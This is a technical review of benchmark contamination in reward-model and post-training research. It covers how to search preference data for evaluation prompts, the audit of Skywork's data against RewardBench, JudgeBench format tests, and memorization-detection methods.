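Even when a paper uses a separate judge for evaluation, that judge may be related to the one used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes policies trained with either a small Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and evaluated by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that took no part in training. GPT-OSS-120B is from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, but not the Qwen model. If related judges have similar preferences, the results for policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B may be slightly inflated.

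Even the same scorer can give different results if it reads the output in another format. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) trained a policy to write checklists of findings, which a checker used to look for errors in radiologists' reports. The policy was tested on patients it had not seen in training, with the training checker and two others. The other two checkers both got better at telling good reports from bad ones, but the results failed a criterion that also took false alarms into account. In one of the two test sets, the training checker's false alarms rose by 12.0 points when it read the checklists as the policy wrote them, and by 6.9 points when it read them in the format used during training. The labels came from the radiologists' reports, and nobody checked them against the images.

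**Shared prompts.** Fewer papers in the table have documented matches between training and evaluation prompts, and these matches are easier to remove. Djuhera and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, among other datasets, and reported TruthfulQA scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports removing the few training prompts that were likely copies of evaluation prompts but keeping those with familiar templates. Its reward includes programs that check length, format and required words, and two of its five evaluation suites also test explicit constraints. Training can therefore improve a policy's ability to follow such constraints without using any test prompts.

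The third is *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes two NVIDIA models. The developers checked their post-training data against 30 benchmarks, looking for paraphrases and translations as well as copies. They removed 20,671 samples, including 5,878 from the reinforcement-learning data. The removed samples were only about 0.09% of the total, but they matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The developers wanted to avoid inflated scores. They note that they also use these benchmarks to choose between versions of a model during training, so if some scores are inflated, they may choose the wrong version.

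In the table, a dash means only that there is no entry for that point. It does not mean "none".

| Paper | Training prompts | Source of the reward | Evaluation | Final scorer | Kind of overlap | Separation or decontamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly customers' prompts | Reward model fitted to people's rankings | Prompts from other customers | People | Same source | Split by customer |
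| Lightman and colleagues (2023) | 12,000 MATH problems | People's labels for each step | 500 other MATH problems, newer exams | Known answers | Same source (MATH only) | Held-out problems |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts | None in the main experiment: the policy copies answers by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama | Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 | The same three models | Same scorer, on purpose | None in the main text |
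| Djuhera and colleagues (2025) | Five preference datasets | Existing preference labels | 14 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA | Each benchmark's own rule | Same prompts (TruthfulQA) | — |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) | Synthetic and curated data | — | 30 benchmarks checked | — | Same and reworded prompts | Search and removal |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* (2026) | 13,000 prompts for instructions, writing and decisions | Judge with rubrics, plus code checkers | Five suites for instructions and writing | Checkers and judges | Same templates, a few likely copies | Copies removed, templates kept |
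| Bansal and colleagues (2026) | 79,000 Natural Questions examples | Retrieval score and judge | 9,000 examples from the same dataset | Retrieval measures | Same source, related scorer | Separate split |
| Raychev and colleagues (2026) | Creative-writing prompts | Judges trained on Gold's labels | 1,000 story prompts | Gold | Same source, related scorer, choice of best snapshots | Evaluation prompts excluded |
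| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* (2026) | 100,000 items from a data mixture | Labels from a gold-standard judge | 738 examples from the same mixture | Gold-standard labels | Same source, same labeler | — |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) | — | Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B | Test sets with rubrics | GPT-OSS-120B | Related scorer in one of two cases | Separate final judge |
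| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 80,000 LinkedIn profiles | Qwen judge, in some runs with a rule against copying | Profiles from other countries | Llama judge with an extended rubric | Same source, partly shared rubric | Split by country, separate judge |
| *Unmentioned Checklist Findings* (2026) | Chest radiograph data | A checker that reads the checklists | Unseen patients | Training checker and two others | Same source, training scorer among the final ones | Split by patient, separate checkers |

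Seven papers out of twelve is 58%, but this is not a reliable estimate for the field. Even if the twelve had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 85%. Reducing the margin to five points either way would require nearly 400 randomly chosen papers, and the coders would have to agree on what counts as overlap.

No paper in the table is marked "none" under overlap. That entry would require someone to have compared the training data with the evaluation and found no overlap, and it would cover only the kinds of overlap the comparison could detect. A paper that doesn't mention overlap may still have some.

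Raychev and colleagues write that the "intended construction procedure" left the evaluation prompts out of the policies' training data. They also say that they no longer have every original record of how they prepared the data. The exclusion probably worked. A statement like this is better evidence than no statement, but a search of the final training file would be better still.

*Olmo 3* concentrates its search for benchmark text on a late stage of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. By the same reasoning, preference data should be searched at least as carefully, since models train on them later still. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search of post-training data for exact copies, shared runs of eight words and passages with similar meaning. When a paper calls its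 data "decontaminated", a reader should check which stage of training data was searched and whether the search included the prompts used to train the scorer.

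## Searching open training data for benchmark prompts

Anyone can search open training data for the prompts in an evaluation suite, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a match. In 2024, a search of preference data from Skywork, an AI company, flagged 6.6% of the pairs. In 2026, another team searched different data under a narrower rule and flagged 0.2% of the prompts. These percentages don't show which dataset had less overlap, because the searches used different matching rules.

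### The search in order

Quick, literal comparisons come first, and slower ones that depend on meaning come later.

1. Collect every prompt that had a part in training. This includes the reward model's preference pairs, the prompts that the policy answered during reinforcement learning, any examples in a judge's instructions, and the prompts that developers used to choose between versions. Include every turn of a conversation, since a user may paste in a test question halfway through. Record the dataset and row that each prompt came from.
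2. Normalize the training prompts and the evaluation prompts in the same way, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. This usually means converting the text to lowercase, removing punctuation and collapsing repeated spaces. Keep the originals too, because in mathematics and code a symbol may be the only difference between two problems.
3. Search for exact matches between whole prompts. An n-gram search can't find a prompt shorter than n words, and some test prompts are very short. For example, Malik and colleagues use "Name a color of the rainbow" in RewardBench 2.
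4. Search for n-gram matches. These reveal prompts that someone has shortened, extended or pasted into a longer request.
5. Search for paraphrases, using an embedding model to find training prompts with similar meanings and a language model to check whether they pose the same task.
6. Read a sample by hand, including some prompts that the search almost flagged.

Steps 4 and 5 involve the most judgment. The person searching has to decide how long a run of shared words must be, how much of the prompt it must cover, and how similar in meaning two prompts must be to count as a match.

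### How long a match should be

A search for n-word matches can flag ordinary phrases if n is small and miss lightly edited copies if n is large. For example, if someone copies a 25-word test prompt and changes only the thirteenth word, the longest unchanged runs are 12 words each, so a search for 13-word matches misses the copy but a search for eight-word matches finds it. The 13-word search that Cui and colleagues ran on UltraFeedback could have missed copies like this.

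In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared search settings on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose pretraining data they could search. Nobody had a list of the matches that mattered, so they judged each setting by its estimated performance gain, a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the search did not flag. They call this the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM).

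They tried runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, settings above 8 missed items on which the models seemed to have an advantage. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 8-token runs matched 67.9% of items, while 10-token runs matched only 33.8%. Ignoring runs that appeared only once in the training data also missed items that seemed to matter. Eight tokens are often fewer than eight words, so these results are a reason to be especially wary of 13-word searches.

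A short n needs a second rule to control false alarms, usually a minimum share of the evaluation prompt that the matches must cover. Singh and colleagues compared four ways to measure that share. Suppose a test prompt has 40 words, and two separate stretches of it, one of ten words and one of eight, also appear in the training data. With n set to 8, and counting words instead of tokens for simplicity, the measures work like this:

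- The share of words that belong to any match is 18 out of 40, or 0.45.
- The share of eight-word runs that match is 4 out of 33, or 0.12. A 40-word prompt contains 33 such runs, and the two stretches contain three and one of them.
- A third measure also counts words, but lets a match continue past a few replaced words. If there are none to skip, it gives 0.45 again.
- The longest match alone covers 10 words out of 40, or 0.25.

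The longest-match measure did best overall, detecting a statistically significant gain for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark. None of the other three measures detected one for more than 37. It was the only measure that detected any gains on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of programming problems. Its advantage is that it doesn't add up fragments of text from unrelated documents. Changing the number of replaced words a search allowed made almost no difference, perhaps because people who edit a prompt also insert and delete words, which the method didn't handle.

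Even with this measure, the search found some meaningless matches, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in mathematics word problems. The best minimum share ranged from about 0.05 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, to 0.40 on Natural Questions, but varied much less between models on the same benchmark. A threshold taken from a paper about another benchmark may therefore be far too strict or far too lenient.

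These numbers come from pretraining data and shouldn't be used unchanged to search preference data, which is much smaller and which a model sees much later. The evidence is also correlational, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, so flagged items may be easier for some other reason. But a fairly short n, combined with the share of the item covered by the longest match, is a sensible starting point.

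### Requiring a distinctive element

Searches for writing prompts are especially prone to false matches. Two requests for a 2,000-word academic essay with a clear thesis, supporting evidence and a balanced conclusion may share most of their words even if one is about coral reefs and the other about tax law. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* therefore rejected a search based on the share of individual words that two prompts have in common.

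Their rule removes a training prompt if it matches an evaluation prompt exactly after normalization. It also removes a training prompt that has enough n-gram overlap with an evaluation prompt and shares something distinctive with it, such as a quoted title, a named person or organization, the name of a report, or a long passage of reference material. The required overlap depends on the benchmark.

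The rule removed 27 of the 12,999 prompts. All 27 came from a set of 5,000 writing prompts, and 12 of them matched WritingBench while 15 matched Creative Writing v3. The rule found no matches with the other three suites, including IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model obeys explicit constraints.

The absence of matches with IFEval and IFBench is weaker evidence than it looks. A prompt such as "Describe your morning in exactly three sentences without using commas" contains no title or name, so a reworded copy might share nothing that this rule counts as distinctive. For suites like these, an unusual combination of constraints would be a better distinctive element. The rule works better for writing tasks built around a particular story, document or person.

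### Finding paraphrases and checking by hand

An n-gram search cannot find a thorough paraphrase or a translation. This is a practical problem for reward model benchmarks because some are altered versions of others. According to Malik and colleagues, ReWordBench contains RewardBench's prompts with changes such as typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench contains translations of them. A search for M-RewardBench's translated prompts might find no matches even if the training set contained all the English originals.

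An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to prompts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. But no single cut-off separates copies from prompts that are merely similar. "Write a poem about autumn" and "Write a poem about spring" may well score higher than a test question and a loose paraphrase of it. Two mathematics problems that differ in one number may get almost the same vector, even though their answers differ.

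A language model can make these distinctions, but using it to compare every benchmark prompt with every training prompt would be slow. RewardBench has 2,985 items and Skywork's preference data has 81,973 pairs, so that would take about 245 million comparisons. If an embedding search first retrieves the five nearest training prompts for each benchmark prompt, the language model has fewer than 15,000 comparisons to make. But it can only judge the prompts that the search retrieves. In a small pilot, Singh and colleagues found that an embedding search was feasible but missed too many of the samples it should have found. They also point out that similar meaning isn't always a problem. A model has to learn a fact from some text, and a sentence that states the fact is not a copy of the test question about it.

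The final check is to read a random sample of the flagged prompts. It helps to sort them into copies, reworded copies, shared templates and stock phrases, and report how many fall into each group. If 60 of 100 sampled matches are real copies, the share among all matches is probably between 50% and 70%.

Checking unflagged prompts is harder, because real copies should be rare among them. If someone reads 300 at random and finds no copies, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a dataset of 80,000 prompts could still contain hundreds of copies. Reading the prompts that came closest to the threshold is more efficient.

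### The audit of Skywork's preference data

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) suits such a search because most of its prompts came from existing datasets. It has four main sections. Chat uses prompts from the chatbot tests AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and Chat Hard uses MT-Bench and LLMBar. Safety combines two public tests of when a model should refuse a request with AI2's own examples. Reasoning has 447 mathematics problems from PRM800K and 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages. Mathematics and code have equal weight in this section, so each mathematics problem counts more than twice as much as each language version of a programming problem.

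*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled 81,973 preference pairs from seven public datasets and trained two reward models on them. In October 2024, the models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench's public leaderboard. About 73% of the pairs came from datasets made with Magpie, a method in which a chat model generates the user's message.

natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, published the results of a search for RewardBench prompts in this data, along with the script. The script counts shared runs of seven to thirteen words. The upper limit has no effect on which prompts it flags, since any longer run contains a run of seven. Longer runs only raise the overlap score that the script uses to rank the matches. A single shared run of $L$ words, with no repeated phrases and at least 13 words long, gets a score of

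$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1)=7L-63.$$

The top match, a request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, scored 2,128. If the shared text is one unbroken run, it is 313 words long, far too long for a coincidence. Another match, a request to act as a novelist, scored 350, which corresponds to 59 words.

The script has limitations that affect the counts. It uses a standard text-processing library that drops one-character words and punctuation by default, so two mathematics problems that differ only in a single digit or a variable name can still match. It also reads only the first message of each conversation, although conversations in one of Skywork's sources average 3.9 turns.

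In all, the search matched 673 benchmark prompts, distributed as follows when natolambert's counts are grouped by section:

| RewardBench section | Items | Matched prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 530 | 37% |
| All four | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

Of the 530 matches in Reasoning, 233 are in mathematics and 297 are in code. They probably represent far fewer separate tasks. Each programming language had between 44 and 53 matches, so about 50 problems, repeated across languages, could account for nearly all the matches in code. The published script also searches each source separately and adds up the results, so a benchmark prompt that matched two sources would count twice.

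Some of the 530 may also be stock phrases. natolambert's three published examples are all long conversational prompts, which are the easiest to recognize as copies. natolambert also released the full set of matching prompts, so anyone can check the mathematics and code prompts.

The search flagged 5,402 prompts among the 81,973 training pairs. Skywork removed the flagged pairs from one source, Magpie Ultra, whose prompts came from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. That left 445 flagged prompts in the rest of the data. About 4,957 had therefore come from Magpie Ultra, or 18% of that source, compared with 0.8% of everything else.

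natolambert suspected that Meta had trained the model on some of the benchmark prompts and that it repeated them when asked to invent a user's message, but said that the origin of each prompt needed more study. The concentration in Magpie Ultra fits this explanation. However, a smaller model in the same family, Llama 3.1 70B, produced another 29,682 of the pairs, and at most 1.5% of those had flagged prompts. The larger model may have memorized more, or the two datasets' creators may have prompted their models differently. The counts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

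Skywork's cleaned version, v0.2, still matched 460 benchmark prompts. The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts but cut the number of matched benchmark prompts by only 32%. Apparently, many Magpie Ultra prompts had matched the same few benchmark prompts, about 23 for each benchmark prompt that no longer matched. Liu and colleagues describe the remaining overlap as minor, scattered and likely benign. It is a small share of the training data, but 460 prompts are 15% of the benchmark. natolambert released a different cleaned version that contains none of the matches the script had found.

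Liu and colleagues ran the same script on two other popular preference datasets and found similar overlap. In Preference 700K, a mixture that includes UltraFeedback, 15,349 training prompts matched 800 benchmark prompts. In Nectar, 2,394 training prompts matched 381 benchmark prompts.

Preference 700K had more overlap than Skywork's original data but produced lower scores. When Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on Preference 700K, they averaged 86.9 and 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 and 93.8 for the models trained on Skywork's original data. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the overlap was harmless, but it does show that counting matches is not a way to estimate how much scores are inflated.

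natolambert also added a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the Skywork data. This is useful to readers, but a model trained only on Preference 700K would have no flag, even though that dataset matched more of the benchmark than Skywork's data did.

### Scores after the overlapping data was removed

Skywork then retrained both reward models on the cleaned data, and their average scores rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. If the removed prompts had been inflating the scores, retraining should have lowered them, most clearly in Reasoning, where 37% of the items had matches. But the Reasoning score also rose for both models.

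*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later reported scores for the original and retrained models on six other tests of reward models. The table combines both sets of results.

| Test | 8B, original | 8B, retrained | 27B, original | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
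| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preference | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |

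Liu and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that scores rose in every category except Chat. That is true of the 8B model, but the 27B model's score rose slightly in Chat and fell 1.5 points in Chat Hard.

They inspected the removed prompts by hand and saw no obvious difference from the others. They hypothesized that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. They left a closer look at the answers for future work.

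This is plausible because the two datasets chose their preferred answers differently. In Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote both answers and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the preferred one. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the better answer is a reference solution and the worse one is a language model's incorrect attempt. A reward model trained on the Magpie version of a problem would have learned which of two Llama answers ArmoRM chose. That could be little help in recognizing the reference solution, and it might even teach the reward model to favor answers that look like Llama's.

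If the removed pairs were simply bad data, both models should have improved on most of the six other tests after retraining. Averaged over those tests, the 8B model fell by 1.3 points and the 27B model rose by 0.8. Both improved on JudgeBench and both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations and declined on the other three, though some of the changes were tiny. So poor quality alone is not a good explanation, but the pairs may still have conflicted with RewardBench's own labels.

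RM-Bench is the most informative of the six because it draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench but has different answers. The 8B model lost 7.1 points on it after retraining without the removed pairs. Leakage could explain the drop, since the pairs may have helped the model on RM-Bench even though they didn't help on RewardBench. They may also have improved the model's general ability in mathematics and code, which would not count as leakage. The 27B model lost only 0.9 points, so neither explanation has strong support.

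After retraining, the 27B model's Reasoning score on the first RewardBench rose by two points. Malik and colleagues report that its mathematics score on RewardBench 2, which has new mathematics prompts, fell from 70.5 to 67.2. This pattern is also consistent with a conflict with the first benchmark's labels, but the drop amounts to only about six of 183 problems.

Liu and colleagues retrained the models with the same training settings but used a small validation set from the cleaned Magpie data to decide when to stop. They mention this early stopping only for the retrained models, so some of the change in scores may have come from stopping at a different point.

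The first retraining also left the other 445 flagged prompts in place. Liu and colleagues then trained again with every matching pair removed. They report "virtually identical" results with little tuning, but give no figures. This makes it less likely that the remaining matches were raising the scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect from paraphrases, which the script couldn't find.

They report no repeated runs either, so it is hard to tell a real improvement of half a point from chance. With this many test items, each average has a standard error of about half a point, although comparing two models on the same items is more precise. Training adds further variation. Malik and colleagues' results include two pairs of reward models with the same listed settings, and the RewardBench scores differed by 0.1 points in one pair and 0.3 in the other. Skywork's gains were larger than these differences,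 but two pairs are too few to show how much scores usually vary.

The improvement could come from having less Magpie Ultra data. To test this, the researchers could have removed about 5,000 random pairs from Magpie Ultra as a control and retrained several times. Other changes to the data had larger effects. When Liu and colleagues used manual inspection and several language models to filter the original data down to 66,000 pairs, the scores rose to 94.9 and 96.3. They said it was unclear whether scores this high reflected overfitting or a better reward model. They had also compared eight loss functions on RewardBench and kept the one with the highest average, so the benchmark would have influenced the model even if the training data were clean.

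## Testing a model whose training data is closed

Skywork published the training data for its first reward models, so natolambert could search it for RewardBench prompts. The company did not release the preference data for its second series, Skywork-Reward-V2, which came out in July 2025. Anyone who wants to know whether those models were trained on a test has to experiment on the models themselves. They can change a detail of the test that shouldn't matter, write new prompts, or look for statistical traces of memorization. Any of these methods can find evidence of a problem, but a model that passes may still have been trained on the test.

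### Changing a detail that should not matter

The highest-scoring model in the new series is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (the 40M model). The most similar model, the 26M model, started from the same language model and trained on 26 million preference pairs that Liu and colleagues selected from a pool of 40 million. The 40M model trained on the same pairs plus some of the 14 million they discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in those added pairs.

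In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang explains why the results looked too good to be true. The 40M model beat every earlier reward model on seven tests, and it raised the best score on RM-Bench from 86% to 96%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a scorer can tell correct answers to hard questions from incorrect ones, it did about as well as o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. O3-mini-high writes thousands of tokens before it decides, whereas a reward model reads the answer and outputs one number.

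Wang tested the suspicion on 154 JudgeBench items that use questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. JudgeBench adds an instruction at the end of each question to repeat the chosen letter five times (KKKKK for K), probably to help a program extract the answer. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers. Each answer still gave its letter once, so correct answers stayed correct. A reward model that relies on the content should score about the same on both versions.

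All five of the Skywork models that Wang tried scored lower without the instruction, and the 40M model lost the most:

| Model | With the instruction | Without it | Drop in points | Drop in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26M | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 9 |
| First series, 8B, original | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
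| First series, 8B, retrained | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 9 |

A net loss of 21 items out of 154 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Wang gives only the scores, so it is unclear how many verdicts changed in each direction. If the 40M model got 21 items newly wrong and none newly right, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 13 to 29 items. If it got 31 newly wrong and 10 newly right, the interval is about 9 to 33.

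The comparison with the 26M model is less secure. The 40M model's score fell by 14 more items than the 26M model's. Assuming the two models' changes were independent, that difference is 2.8 standard errors if neither model got any items newly right, which is fairly strong evidence, but only 1.7 if each got ten newly right. Small differences in setup also matter at this scale. On the unedited items, Wang's scores amount to 124 correct for the 40M model and 115 for the 26M model, while Liu and colleagues' amount to 123 and 118. The three-item difference for the 26M model is nearly half of its drop.

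Which model stands out also depends on how the drop is measured. Guessing gets 50% on these items, so the 40M model's lead over guessing shrank from 30.5 points to 16.9, a loss of 45%. The two first-series models lost about 60% and 65% of their leads, so the 40M model is no longer the outlier by this measure, although those leads were too small for the percentages to be reliable. The 40M model still lost a much larger share of its lead than the 26M model, which lost 19%.

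Scores can drop for reasons other than training on JudgeBench. A string like KKKKK clearly shows which answer the writer chose, and any reward model might use it. That could explain why the first-series models' scores fell too, although those models date from around the time JudgeBench came out and there was little opportunity to train them on it. Some incorrect answers may also have failed to repeat the letter properly, which a reward model should penalize, and the edit would have removed the evidence of that mistake.

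Another possibility is that the swapped pairs in the 40M model's extra training data taught it to pay more attention to how an answer ends, without containing anything from JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues say that they lacked the budget to verify this part of the data rigorously and that it may include noisy preferences.

Wang concludes that the 40M model was substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the other models, and that it may have trained on benchmark data. The first conclusion is reasonable if "overfitted" means that the model depended on the format of the prompts. It beat the 26M model by nine items with the instruction and trailed it by five without the instruction. But the test gives no direct evidence that the 40M model had seen the questions. A reward model that had memorized every question could also pass, as long as it recognized the correct answers without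 the five-letter strings.

Skywork's JudgeBench score is the plain average of four categories, so a drop of 13.6 points in one of them would lower the 40M model's overall score of 83.4 by only 3.4 points.

### What Skywork has published since

Skywork does not seem to have replied to the test directly, but in the current version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues report removing every preference pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in any of their benchmarks. The sentence that asks for the repeated letter has 15 words, so this filter should have caught any training prompt that contained it word for word. If the filter worked as they describe, the 40M model must have learned to rely on the format from something similar, such as a reworded instruction or other answers that end in a repeated letter.

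They later searched for runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts, and used a language model to sort real copies from common phrases. They report that none of the new matches was a real copy. That language model dates from July 2025, so the second search probably came after Wang's post. Outsiders can't repeat the search without the data, and it could have missed paraphrases. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) notes that paraphrases can get into training data by accident through synthetic text, and more than 99% of Skywork's pairs include text written by a language model.

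Wang also objected that Skywork hadn't shown that its reward models could train a good policy. In the current paper, Liu and colleagues test this by training policies from Llama 3.1 8B with several reward models and running them on four chat tests. The policy trained with the 26M model averaged 40.9, compared with 34.4 for the best policy trained with an older Skywork model. The 26M model also agreed with people on 81.2% of comparisons in an internal test, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the 26M model is a real improvement, but neither experiment includes the 40M model, the one that did badly in Wang's test.

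Wang also hypothesized that the base model, Llama 3.1, had been trained on some of the test material. Wang noted that the Llama-based reward model beat the Qwen-based one by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, supposedly after training on the same data. In Skywork's tables, those gaps are between the Llama-based 40M model and the Qwen model, which was trained on less data. When both models are trained on the same data, the gaps shrink to 10.2 and 6.6 points. A reward model that Skywork built on Google's Gemma 2 9B also scored well above the Qwen model on both tests, so the advantage isn't unique to Llama.

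The question matters because researchers still use these models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes the 26M model as the leader on RewardBench 2, and *Skill-RM* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a new judge.

### Writing new prompts

A model cannot have trained on prompts that nobody had written or published when it was trained. RewardBench 2 applies this idea to reward models by using mostly unpublished user prompts. Malik and colleagues narrowed about 3,000 candidate prompts to the final set and produced new answers. For the factuality items, they told some models to make subtle errors and kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For mathematics, they sorted the answers by majority vote and checked every item by hand.

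Part of the 20-point drop in leading models' scores comes from the new format, in which a reward model usually chooses among four answers instead of two. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a reward model prefers the correct answer to any one wrong answer with probability $p$. The correct answer then has odds of $p$ to $1-p$ against each wrong one, and the chance of picking it out of four is

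$$\frac{p}{p+3(1-p)}=\frac{p}{3-2p}.$$

Skywork's original 8B model scored 92.5% on the first RewardBench and 73.1% on RewardBench 2. With $p=0.925$, the formula gives 80.4%, so the format would lower the score by 12 points even if the prompts stayed the same. But the formula treats every item as equally hard. If the model always picked the right answer on 85% of the items and guessed on the rest, it would score 92.5% with two answers to choose from and 88.75% with four, a drop of less than 4 points. The format could therefore explain anywhere from a fifth to well over half of this model's 19-point drop.

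Much of the rest comes from new kinds of task. Skywork's original 8B model, for example, scored only 42.5% on the items about following precise instructions. Its average would be 79.3% without them.

Category scores also suggest that unfamiliar prompts were not the main difficulty. The Focus category uses unpublished human prompts and is designed like Chat Hard in the first RewardBench, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different request. All four of Skywork's first-series models scored higher on Focus than on Chat Hard, even though they had to choose among four answers. If they had done well on Chat Hard mainly by remembering its prompts, their scores should have fallen on Focus, although the wrong answers there may be easier to spot.

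In mathematics, by contrast, the original 8B model's score fell from 96.2% on the first version's Reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, to 62.8% on the new mathematics items. A shortcut in the old test may partly explain the drop. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the preferred answers to RewardBench's mathematics problems often put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favors boxed results could do well on these items without having seen any of them or being able to check the mathematics.

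RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, about a month before the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so its prompts had little time to enter the training data. The 40M model scored 86.5% on it and the 26M model 84.1%. The largest difference was in mathematics, where the 40M model got about ten more of the 183 problems right. This is modest evidence that the extra training data helped in general, and it's less likely that the 40M model's lead comes entirely from familiarity with older tests. It doesn't contradict the JudgeBench result, since a model can be better overall and still rely on a familiar format.

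Scores can drop much further on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety classifiers on public prompts and on new prompts that were also harder. One model's score fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another's fell by only 6.5 points.

Writing and labeling new prompts is expensive. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to get fresh test items. It searches a large pool of unlabeled prompts and answers for the cases on which two reward models disagree most, and only those cases need to be judged. This is an efficient way to decide which of two reward models is better, but accuracy on these cases isn't comparable with a score on a public benchmark, because the cases were selected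 for disagreement.

### Looking for traces of memorization

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on than to similar text it hasn't. Many memorization tests measure this difference. The simplest, the loss test, averages how improbable each token of an answer is under the model. Others use only the least probable tokens, or compare the model's probabilities with those of a model that hasn't trained on the data. These methods suit policies and judges, which write text. A reward model like Skywork's outputs only a score, so it has no text probabilities to test.

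Researchers usually report how well such a test works as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen item that the model trained on as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen item that it didn't train on. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* finds that further training can make these traces harder to detect. The researchers split six benchmarks at random, fine-tuned a Qwen model on worked solutions to one half, and kept the other half for comparison. This raised the model's average score to 47.2, compared with 38.4 after clean fine-tuning. The loss test detected the exposure with an AUC of about 75%, but this fell to 61% after a short round of reinforcement learning on unrelated problems. With more steps, the loss test and two similar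 tests performed close to chance.

The exposed model kept most of its benchmark advantage after reinforcement learning on clean problems. It averaged 45.6, while a clean model that went through the same round averaged 40.5. The difference was 5.0 points, down from 8.8 before that round. The paper reports 7.1 points of remaining inflation because it compares the exposed model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. With a Llama model, the difference fell from 7.4 to 6.3 points.

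The researchers traced the fading signal to clipping, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that limits how much any one answer can change the policy. They argue that clipping mostly affects unusual correct answers, which are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. This leaves typical answers, so the model becomes more confident on unseen questions and the gap between the two halves closes. When they switched clipping off, the AUC stayed at about 73%. Extra fine-tuning on clean examples didn't hide the exposure either, so the training method seems to matter rather than the amount of further training.

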